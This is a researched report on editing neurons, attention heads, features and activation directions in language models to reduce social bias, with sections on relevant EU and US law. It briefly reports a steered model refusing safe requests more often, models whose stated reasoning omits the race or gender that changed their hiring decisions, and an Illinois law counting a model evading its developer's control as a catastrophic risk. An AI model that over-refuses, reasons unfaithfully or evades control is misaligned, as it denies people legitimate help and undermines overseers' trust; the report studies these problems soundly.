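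*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this kind of cancelling explains self-repair in general. The researchers asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the right answer's lead over the wrong one. The researchers measured this by replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from the opposite statement, so using a neutral value instead would presumably have removed less of that lead.

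They then looked at 81 later neurons and other small units whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". They call 52 of these counterweights: each subtracts a roughly fixed proportion of the main neuron's signal, even in the intact model.

Suppose the gap in the hiring model is 2 points. The main neuron lowers Muslim applicants' scores by 3 points, a counterweight adds back 70% of that, or 2.1 points, and other neurons account for the other 1.1 points of the gap. Removing the main neuron also ends the counterweight's contribution, because the counterweight no longer has a signal to cancel. The gap therefore falls by only 0.9 points instead of 3, and the 2.1-point difference could be mistaken for damage that the model has repaired.

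A method that scores neurons by their output weights alone would give the main neuron all 3 points. Lee and colleagues chose their toxic neurons this way. Integrated gradients would give the main neuron about 0.9, because that calculation runs through the rest of the model.

Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. The change in the size of the residual stream explained at most 4.5% of the self-repair they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text, so the two results may have different explanations. Neither study looked at bias. Repair by later layers can't explain why removing the dominant neuron in *Fairness Pruning* changed so little, because that neuron was in the last layer and only the final division came after it.

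### Neurons with more than one use

A developer could respond to duplication and compensation by removing more neurons, but each extra neuron may have other uses. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example from BERT in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They used Dai and colleagues' formula to look for neurons that help BERT choose between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". The same late-layer neuron came up for every plural noun they tried.

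Setting the neuron to zero made plural words less probable, including words such as "several" and "both" that the researchers hadn't used to find it. It also reduced the probability of "scattered", which doesn't require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is correct) but usually appears with one. The neuron's effect seems to depend on which words tend to occur together, and the grammatical rule is only part of that. An edit aimed at a stereotype could similarly affect harmless words that often appear near the stereotyped group's name.

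*Forget-It-All* (2026) removed all the neurons linked to unwanted concepts from image generators. This erased the concepts but also led to poor images. Sparing the small share of these neurons that images in general depend on improved image quality markedly, and the concepts stayed erased.

Developers won't always be able to remove a bias while keeping the neurons that do useful work. Suppose ten neurons each contribute a tenth of a biased answer, and six of them also help the model answer ordinary questions about religion. Removing only the other four leaves 60% of the bias, while removing all ten damages the ordinary answers.

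### What a zero means to the rest of the model

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared setting neurons to zero with shifting them towards other values. They used a multilingual version of BERT and, in one test, the gender of Spanish words. The test had four steps:

1. They ran sentences through the first layers of the model. After layer 2, the model represents each word by 768 numbers. (They call these neurons, although they are positions in the residual stream.)
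2. They ranked the 768 numbers by how much their averages differed between masculine and feminine words.
3. They changed the top 50 for every word that has a gender, and ran the remaining layers.
4. They checked whether the model still produced the original word. The intended result was the same word in the other gender, such as "roja" instead of "rojo" (both mean "red").

| Change to the top 50 | Words the model got wrong | Words that changed as intended |
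|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Shifted towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

So the 50 numbers could affect a word's gender, but an auditor who tested them only by ablation would have concluded that they had no role. About a quarter of the errors after the shift were not changes of gender, which suggests that these numbers have other uses too.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shift changed the numbers much more than ablation did. For each number, the researchers calculated the difference between the two genders' averages, then shifted the number by up to eight times that difference. If a number averages 0.5 for masculine words and 0.3 for feminine ones, ablation changes it by 0.5 for a typical masculine word, to zero. The largest shift changes it by 1.6, to −1.1, far below the feminine average. Smaller shifts produced the intended change in fewer words.

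The task also made ablation look weak, because the sentences had no blanks and the model only had to reproduce words it had been given. In most tests, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 numbers in layer 2 without affecting the output. The result is therefore evidence of duplication at least as much as evidence that zero is a bad replacement value.

The formula in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives a more direct account of what zero does. Take a pair of statements, one true and one false, and let $m$ be the average of a neuron's activations on the two. Let $\Delta$ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

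$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 makes it neutral between the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the opposite statement. The table shows what zeroing does to three neurons when the statement is true.

| Activation on the true statement | Activation on the false statement | Dose from zeroing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 0 | Removes the signal |
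| 3 | 1 | −2 | Signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Signals "true" more strongly than before |

The same operation can remove, reverse or strengthen a signal. Replacing activations with their average is closer to neutral overall, but it can still give a large dose for a pair with a small difference.

The replacement value matters less when the behaviour is a gap between two groups. Any fixed value gives Muslim and Christian applicants the same activation, so the neuron can no longer signal an applicant's religion. But a badly chosen value can still raise or lower everyone's scores and disrupt later layers.

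### Finding a neuron and fixing the behaviour

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model processes a fact is enough to decide where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

They used causal tracing to find where the model stored a fact. They added noise to the subject of the prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They edited the fact with ROME, which rewrites weights in a single feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

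Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work. In most layers, the amount restored during tracing had almost no relation to edit success, and in layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's success rate averaged over 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including making the right answer less likely. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in success on average. That left more for tracing to predict, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

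Many layers may hold the same fact, so an edit in one can override what the others contribute. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the behaviour came from. This reasoning applies less to ablation, which adds nothing that could override other layers. Ablating neurons that don't influence an answer won't change it, so a developer still has to find the right neurons, even if that isn't enough.

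Removing neurons may shift a model's probabilities without changing which word it chooses. When Niu and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had found, the probabilities clearly shifted, but at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect word changed. For example, if the probability of "these" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and that of "this" rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the model still chooses "these".

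Niu and colleagues also tested the model-editing method ROME. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" when the sentence started with Ottawa. After another edit made the model send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons store patterns of word use, and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification. If stereotypes work the same way, an edit may suppress one wording of a stereotype and leave the others.

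Hase and colleagues themselves still defend causal tracing as a way to learn how models work. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better when it edits there. Niu and colleagues reject the suggestion that understanding a model may not help control it. They think researchers have looked at too little of the model, and that tracing whole circuits, including the attention layers, would lead to better edits.

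Dai and colleagues had reported an average fall of 29% in the probability of the right answer for knowledge neurons, and a neuron can contribute that much without determining the answer alone. The grammar test also made it hard for an edit to change BERT's choices, since BERT got 97% to 100% of them right beforehand, probably by wide margins in many cases. Where a model gives a stereotyped answer only slightly more probability than the alternative, the same shift in probability could reverse more of its choices.

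### Relearning after further training

An edit that works at release may not last, because companies keep training their models and users can fine-tune open ones. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to pick out names of people, places and organisations in text. They used Antverg and Belinkov's method to rank the neurons by how differently each responded to place names, and removed the top half of each model's neurons. Then they trained the models on the same task again.

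The table shows F1 scores for finding names of all kinds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

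DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability and regained nearly all of it within two epochs of retraining. The neurons most responsive to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Many of the neurons that took over had previously responded to related things. One had been active on "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and also became active on "Maltese" and, for a time, "Damascus".

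In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more harm than removing place neurons, so the ranking apparently missed the neurons this model depended on most. The retraining was also the kind most favourable to recovery, because it rewarded the models for recognising place names. The recovery shows that a model can quickly relearn a removed ability when trained on it directly, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would restore it.

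Newer studies suggest that an erased behaviour sometimes returns when the model is later trained on other material. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that had learned logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses brought it back, and the weights moved almost straight back along the path the erasure had taken. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that language models recovered forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless text with the same sentence structure, even when that text was about different people or things. Text about the same subjects in a different format did not have this effect.

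*Erase or Hide?* (2025) suggests why erased knowledge can return. Training a model to forget can produce neurons that suppress the knowledge without removing it, so later training only has to weaken the suppression.

In all these models, training caused the forgetting, whereas an ablation removes part of the model. Facts that researchers insert by editing are not permanent either. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that inserted facts survived fine-tuning less often than facts already in the model, about 80% of which survived. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), fine-tuning all of a model's weights undid many more edits than training only a small number of added weights did.

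Removing a neuron can be more permanent than these edits. Martra and colleagues set all three lists of a gated neuron's weights to zero. The gradient for each list is then zero, because it contains a factor that depends on the other two, so ordinary training never changes them. If they had zeroed only the output weights, training could have restored the neuron. But other neurons can still learn to do the same thing, as they did in DistilBERT.

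### When removal should work

Taken together, these mechanisms suggest that removing neurons should work under four conditions:

1. The removed neurons carry nearly all of the signal, including any copies of it.
2. They do little else.
3. The replacement value doesn't send later layers a misleading signal.
4. Later training doesn't quickly teach the remaining neurons the same behaviour.

MILAN's deletion experiment met the second condition fairly well, since accuracy rose overall. But the deletion closed less than half of the gap, so much of the signal probably remained.

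*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that comes closer to meeting the conditions by preparing for the removal during training. The method steers the knowledge that developers may later want to delete into a chosen part of the network, which they can then remove. To test whether the knowledge was really gone, the researchers trained the edited model on the deleted material and counted the steps it needed to catch up with a model that had never lost it.

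The edited model needed 350 training steps, or 92 million tokens of the deleted material, to catch up. A model that had never seen the material, because the researchers had strictly filtered its training data, needed the same number. A model that had learned everything and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 50 steps. If much of the knowledge had leaked into the rest of the network, the edited model should have caught up almost as fast as the unlearned one. However, the edited model was somewhat worse at general knowledge than the models trained on filtered data.

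This approach can't help with a model that has already been trained. It also requires developers to mark the text that contains the unwanted knowledge, though the marking doesn't have to be perfect. That is feasible for a technical subject. But a habit of suggesting lower offers to Black sellers could come from small differences across millions of ordinary documents, and nobody would know which ones to mark.

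## Do edits to other parts of the model work better?

Once a model is trained, its developer can't go back and steer unwanted knowledge into a removable part, but can still edit parts other than individual neurons. Researchers have removed attention heads, turned down sparse autoencoder features, and erased directions in the residual stream. Developers can also write better instructions, train the model further, or filter its answers. All of these methods can be compared by how much bias they remove, whether the improvement carries over to new situations, what else the model loses, and how much work they take.

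### Attention heads

Models have far fewer attention heads than neurons (DistilGPT-2 has 72 heads), so researchers can remove each head in turn and measure the effect on bias directly, instead of estimating it from gradients. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) does this with six models of up to seven billion parameters.

They had each model continue sentences about different groups and scored the toxicity of the continuations. Their bias score adds up each group's distance from the average. If continuations about trans fathers score 0.6 and those about gay fathers score 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. They also measured how much removing each head harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text. They protected the heads whose removal did the most harm (30% of the heads in five of the six models), then removed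 the remaining heads that added most to the bias.

On new prompts of the same kind, gender bias fell by 39.5% in one of the two GPT-Neo models but by only 8% in Llama 2, the largest model. Perplexity rose slightly. Removing random attention heads often made the models collapse.

In the three smallest models, removing the heads chosen for gender also reduced bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation, though it slightly increased religious bias in DistilGPT-2. Liu and colleagues' results in BERT would suggest much less transfer, since the bias neurons they found changed almost completely from one pair of ethnic groups to another.

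Part of the difference may come from how bias is scored. Suppose an edit halves the toxicity of everything the model writes. The toxicity scores fall from 0.6 to 0.3 for text about trans fathers and from 0.8 to 0.4 for text about gay fathers. The bias score also halves, from 0.2 to 0.1, but the text about gay fathers is still a third more toxic. A general drop in toxicity would therefore look like a reduction in every kind of bias.

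Weicheng Ma, Soroush Vosoughi and others at Dartmouth College found the heads differently, by fine-tuning 60 models on text full of stereotypes. This amplified the stereotypes and revealed which heads contributed most to them. Dartmouth's *Zeroing In on the Origins of Bias in Large Language Models* reports that removing those heads significantly reduced stereotypes and had little effect on language ability, but it gives no figures. Vosoughi points out that a developer can adjust the fine-tuning text to keep some group differences, because a patient's age or sex can matter in a medical model.

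The models in both projects are now old. In *Breaking Down Bias*, the study of offers to Black sellers, removing heads from a newer Llama model closed less of the gap than removing neurons did.

### Turning down a labelled feature

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations $x$ as a combination of features:

$$\hat{x} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + c$$

Here $d_1$ is the direction of the first feature, $z_1$ is how active it is, and $c$ is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to keep $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ with only a few features active at a time. A language model can then label each feature from its exemplars, just as it labels neurons.

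To turn feature $f$ down, a researcher replaces $z_f$ with a lower value $\alpha$. The copy $\hat{x}$ is never perfect, so Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ back after the change. Everything except feature $f$ then cancels out:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

Setting the feature to zero subtracts five times its direction if its activation is 5, and changes nothing if the feature is inactive.

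Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested a variant that adds a fixed multiple of the direction whether or not the feature is active. The researchers applied it to 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and politics, varying the multiple, or steering factor, from −20 to 20. The model's general knowledge held up between −5 and 5 and declined sharply outside that range.

The labels did not reliably predict what steering would do. One feature, labelled "Gender bias awareness", was active on discussions of gender bias. Raising its steering factor from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Anthropic explains that its labels, like neuron labels, describe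 when a feature is active, not what it does to the output.

The best results came from turning features up. At a steering factor of 5, a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3% and the age score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. Pan and colleagues also found that strengthening neurons can reduce bias. However, the researchers had 261 combinations of 29 features and nine kinds of bias to choose from, and they estimated each answer from ten samples, so some of the most impressive figures are probably partly luck. In a small comparison on the political questions, ordinary instructions steered the model about as precisely as the features did.

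Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to its target. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it refuse safe requests more often. Steering also lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning, and refusals can't explain the drop because the model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions.

Marks and colleagues came closer to a real debiasing task in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on biased data to predict people's occupations from short biographies, then ablated gender-related features, which made the classifier less biased. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too simple to validate the method, because features that respond to particular words would be enough. If so, ablating them may achieve little more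 than deleting "she" and "his" from the biographies, which needs no sparse autoencoder. A harder test would use biographies where gender had to be inferred from a person's hobbies or school.

In *LLM Neurosurgeon*, Patil, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to remove whole topics from Google's Gemma 2-9B. They report that this reduced bias in the targeted areas without altering the model's core functions. But removing a topic is a crude way to remove a bias. A model that could no longer write about Islam wouldn't associate Muslims with terrorism, but it also couldn't answer a question about Ramadan. A general knowledge test might contain too few such questions to reveal the loss.

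### Erasing race and gender

The strongest results against bias come from a method that needs neither labels nor a second network. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job applicants. They used real résumés and changed only the names, to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt also included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

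With short prompts, these instructions worked. The interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than about two percentage points in all four open models. Then Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap rose from 2 points to 11 in Mistral Small 24B, and to between 6 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones, and women over men. Cutting all the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

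They then edited the open models in four steps:

1. They ran each model on invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, with the person's race or gender varied, and averaged the activations for each group in every layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, and rescaled the result to get a direction $u$ of length 1.
3. They calculated $b$, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$.
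4. While the model read the résumés, they moved the activations for every token to that midpoint, in every layer:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\, u$$

If white applicants average 4 along $u$ and Black applicants average 2, then $b$ is 3, and the edit sets every applicant's position to 3. This is similar to mean ablation, but it works on a direction instead of a neuron. The replacement value mattered here too. Setting the position to zero worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral, but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

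After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of applicants the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

The edit also worked on real résumés, although its directions came from invented scenarios. It worked even when the only hint of race was membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, and the edit removed most of this gap. Few of the neuron edits have been tested on such indirect hints. But an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) to erase race from two smaller models, cited by Karvonen and Marks, only halved the bias and generalised poorly to prompts with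 a different template.

Erasing a direction might work better than removing neurons because it also deals with neurons that have duplicate effects. Moving everyone to the midpoint along that direction cancels the combined effect of all the neurons that write along it, and repeating this in every layer cancels anything that later layers add back. The study didn't test this explanation.

The edit gives both groups the same position along $u$, so it removes an advantage whichever group the model favours. Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggested lower offers to Black sellers, but the models in the hiring test preferred Black applicants. Removing only the neurons that disadvantage Black people could narrow the gap in offers but widen the gap in hiring.

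The hiring test covered only two races, two genders and résumés from information technology, and it left out detailed job descriptions. The edit also applies to every token, whatever the user is asking about. That suits a screening tool, but a general chatbot sometimes has to use a person's race or sex, for instance to answer a medical question. A small drop in average MMLU accuracy could hide a larger loss on such questions.

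### Instructions, further training and filters

Instructions take almost no effort, but the hiring test shows how easily they can fail. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) also criticize instructions as unreliable in *FairSteer*, and add that fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and can make a model forget other things. They were introducing a rival method that steers activations, so they had reason to stress these faults. Steering also takes some preparation. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) used 300 examples for each of eight kinds of bias, plus more to choose the layer and the strength.

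*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of methods for getting two Gemma-2 models to mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Instructions in the prompt worked best and fine-tuning came second, while sparse autoencoder features were not competitive. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with a zero on any of them scored zero overall.

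Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the features had been badly chosen. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best 50 matches. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but it still did worse than prompting. Part of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering with these features as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

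The AxBench ranking may not apply to bias, because AxBench tests whether a method can add something to an answer. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention baseball, and anyone can check the result. If it is told to ignore race, however, it has to suppress an influence that may never appear in its text. In the hiring test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

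That result is also a bad sign for output filters, which check a model's answers before the user sees them. Neither AxBench nor the hiring test included one. A filter can block an insult, but the rejection of a Black applicant looks the same whether or not race played a part. Karvonen and Marks had GPT-4o review the explanations that models gave in biased settings, and it found no mention of race or gender. A filter that reads one answer at a time would probably have let all of these answers through.

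Fine-tuning is harder to judge because the hiring study didn't try it. Fine-tuning reduced toxicity much more than the edits in *Circuit Breaking* did, but to remove a hiring bias this way, developers would need to compare the model's answers about otherwise identical applicants.

The table puts these results next to Gamboa and colleagues' neuron removal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Change in bias | New situations tested | Reported loss | What it requires |
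|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing neurons (Gamboa and colleagues) | BBQ score from 0.47 to 0.07 | A different question format | 10.3 points of general knowledge | Sentence pairs and attribution |
| Removing heads (Zayed and colleagues) | 8% to 39.5% lower gender bias | Other types of bias, in small models | Slightly higher perplexity | Tests with individual heads removed |
| Turning up one feature (Anthropic) | BBQ score about 3% lower | Nine types of bias | No loss of BBQ accuracy | A sparse autoencoder with labels |
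| Erasing directions (Karvonen and Marks) | Gaps of up to 11 points cut to under 2.5 | Real résumés and college affiliations | 0.1 to 3.7 points of general knowledge | Scenarios that vary race and gender |
| Instructions (Karvonen and Marks) | Gaps under about 2 points, but up to 11 with realistic details | Company details | None measured | A few sentences |

The bias figures come from different tests, so they don't show which method removes the most bias. A model can lower its BBQ score by answering "unknown" more often, which isn't an option when it has to say yes or no to an applicant. The losses of general knowledge are easier to compare, and erasing directions caused smaller ones. But the studies also used different models, and none tested neuron removal and direction erasing on the same résumés.

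### The case for neurons

Neurons may be more useful than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper from Transluce and Stanford, argues that researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because of an unfair comparison. Earlier circuit studies used the numbers that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream instead of the neurons inside the block. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, a faster attribution method, closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features.

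About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for almost all of the model's preference for the right verb in sentences such as "The parents are". The preference hardly changed when the researchers replaced all the other neurons with their averages, and it almost disappeared when they replaced only these 200. No one has removed bias nearly as cleanly. However, the test sentences followed the same templates as the ones used to find the neurons. The researchers also counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so they could remove it at one word and leave it active at the others, which a permanent ablation cannot do.

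Working with neurons also avoids the need to train, store and run a second network, the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder only approximates the model's activations, so it could miss some of what drives a biased answer.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) largely supports this view. It examines 13 published transcoders, which are networks similar to sparse autoencoders but trained to imitate a whole feed-forward block. Many of their features were close copies of single neurons, and in late layers these copies made up roughly half of all feature activity. The other features varied more between training runs, so two auditors who each trained a transcoder on the same model could get different lists of features.

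The copies were active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so turning down one of these features would probably do less unintended damage than ablating the matching neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons were worse than transcoder features at isolating specific phrases, which matters for bias. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a newer design with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but became harder to interpret at weaker ones.

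"Sikh man" is also a two-word phrase. If neurons represent small groups as poorly as they represent such phrases, there may be no single neuron that a developer could remove to reduce a bias against Sikhs. The developer could still compute a direction from prompts that differ only in the person's religion.

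## Is neuron editing reliable enough for regulators and safety decisions?

A developer who edits a model can rerun a test to see whether the answers improved. A regulator, an auditor or a manager deciding on a release has a harder task, because they must judge how the edit affects answers nobody has tested. How strong the evidence must be depends on how they want to use it.

### Leads, repairs and proofs

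An investigator can use neuron labels to decide what to test. Suppose a search of the labels in a hiring model turns up a neuron labeled "headscarves", and attribution suggests that it contributes to rejections. The investigator can then send the model pairs of applications that differ only in a mention of a headscarf. If both versions get the same answers, the investigator has lost only a few hours. Labels that are wrong half the time are therefore good enough for this purpose, as long as nobody treats a search that finds nothing as evidence that the model is unbiased.

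When a developer edits neurons to repair a model, the repair succeeds if the model's answers improve on tests that weren't used to choose the neurons. It can succeed even when the explanation of why it works is wrong or missing, as it was for Ghorbani and Zou's face classifier.

It is much harder to use neurons to prove that a model is free of a fault, because someone would have to show that they had found everything that could cause it. If a bias depends on 20 neurons and a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it has only about a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of finding all 20. Real searches by label are probably far less thorough, and some biases may have no dedicated neurons. Even a causal test showing that a neuron contributes to a bias can't rule out other causes.

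Researchers seldom claim this kind of proof. Barez and colleagues warn that a confirmed mechanism may not even provide reliable control, though Niu and colleagues are more hopeful. Ma and colleagues, who studied offers to Black sellers, think removing neurons might be useful for reducing bias in narrow contexts. Their view supports using neuron removal for repairs, but the developer would still have to test each one.

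### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's main duty on bias is in Article 10, which covers high-risk AI systems such as hiring tools. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires companies to examine their training and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Companies must take appropriate measures against any biases they find. The data must also be sufficiently representative and suit the setting where the system will operate.

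Article 10 neither mentions nor rules out evidence from inside a model, such as neurons or activations, so a company could present neuron removal as one of its measures against bias. But the duty concerns data, so the company would still have to check whether its test data contained enough Sikh applicants to reveal a problem.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies will be able to use these standards to show that they comply, which could give internal evidence an official role that Article 10 doesn't.

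For most systems already on the market by those dates, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A company that later removed neurons from an old hiring tool would have to decide whether the edit was a significant design change. If it was, the whole tool would come under the new rules, even if the company made the edit to reduce bias.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or religion. The Act already let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The EU has now extended this permission to companies that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), companies must first consider using non-sensitive or synthetic data, and the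 change does not require them to look for bias.

Ma and colleagues' price test would not have needed this permission, because its sellers were invented. A company might need it to check whether an edit helped its real applicants.

### An outcome test for image generators

Another part of the Omnibus shows how EU law may treat a technical repair. From 2 December 2026, the Act will ban AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It will also ban systems that people could foreseeably use to make such images, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

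The regulation's introductory text lists measures that could count as safeguards, including data cleaning, training the model to refuse, and filters on prompts and outputs. Removing neurons or weights isn't on the list, but the list only gives examples. More importantly, a safeguard has to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of them, even when people make foreseeable attempts to get around it "without significant technical modification".

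A developer could try to meet this standard by deleting weights linked to nudity, as Yang, Cao and Xu did in Stable Diffusion. The developer would then have to test the edited model, including with adversarial prompts, because such prompts had brought nudity back after an earlier type of repair. A list of deleted weights would show that the developer had tried, but not that the edit worked. Retraining the model to produce nudity again would probably count as a significant technical modification, so the provider might not have to prevent it.

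The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build products on. According to Ma and colleagues, these rules don't require the developer of such a model to address every use that others make of it. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Orrick notes that the Office's powers to request information and carry out inspections are now clearer. The Office could presumably ask about experiments on neurons, and a company that gives it incomplete or misleading information can be fined.

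### Discrimination by a hiring tool

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US test of how discrimination law applies to AI hiring tools. Workday sells software that screens job applicants for employers. Mobley claims that its AI tools discriminated against him and violated three federal laws, which cover age, disability, and characteristics such as race and religion.

Workday might be liable for discrimination along with the employers who use its hiring software. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the judge let the claim continue because Workday could plausibly be the employers' "agent", since they appeared to have given it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The decision depended heavily on how automated the software was and how much authority it had.

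In 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants across the country to join the age claim. Workday argued in January 2026, HR Dive reports, that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, or harm to one group from a practice that looks neutral. The court allowed the claims anyway. In July 2026 it refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. None of these rulings decides whether Workday discriminated.

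A disparate impact claim is about results. Suppose a tool advances 30% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones. If the vendor removes every neuron labelled as age-related and the rates stay the same, the edit hasn't helped older applicants and does little to help the vendor defend against a claim. If both rates become 30%, the edit has helped future applicants, but people the tool rejected earlier could still have a claim.

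Internal evidence might still help to explain how a tool in such a case could infer age without being given it. An expert could show that a neuron responds to graduation years, and that changing its activation changes the scores of older applicants. A label alone would be much weaker evidence, because a neuron labelled "older people" might respond mainly to text about pensions.

Government agencies have become less likely to bring disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop relying on disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The Workday case has continued because private individuals brought it.

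### Audits in Illinois

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois was the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, covers catastrophic risks but not bias. It defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed factors, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations.

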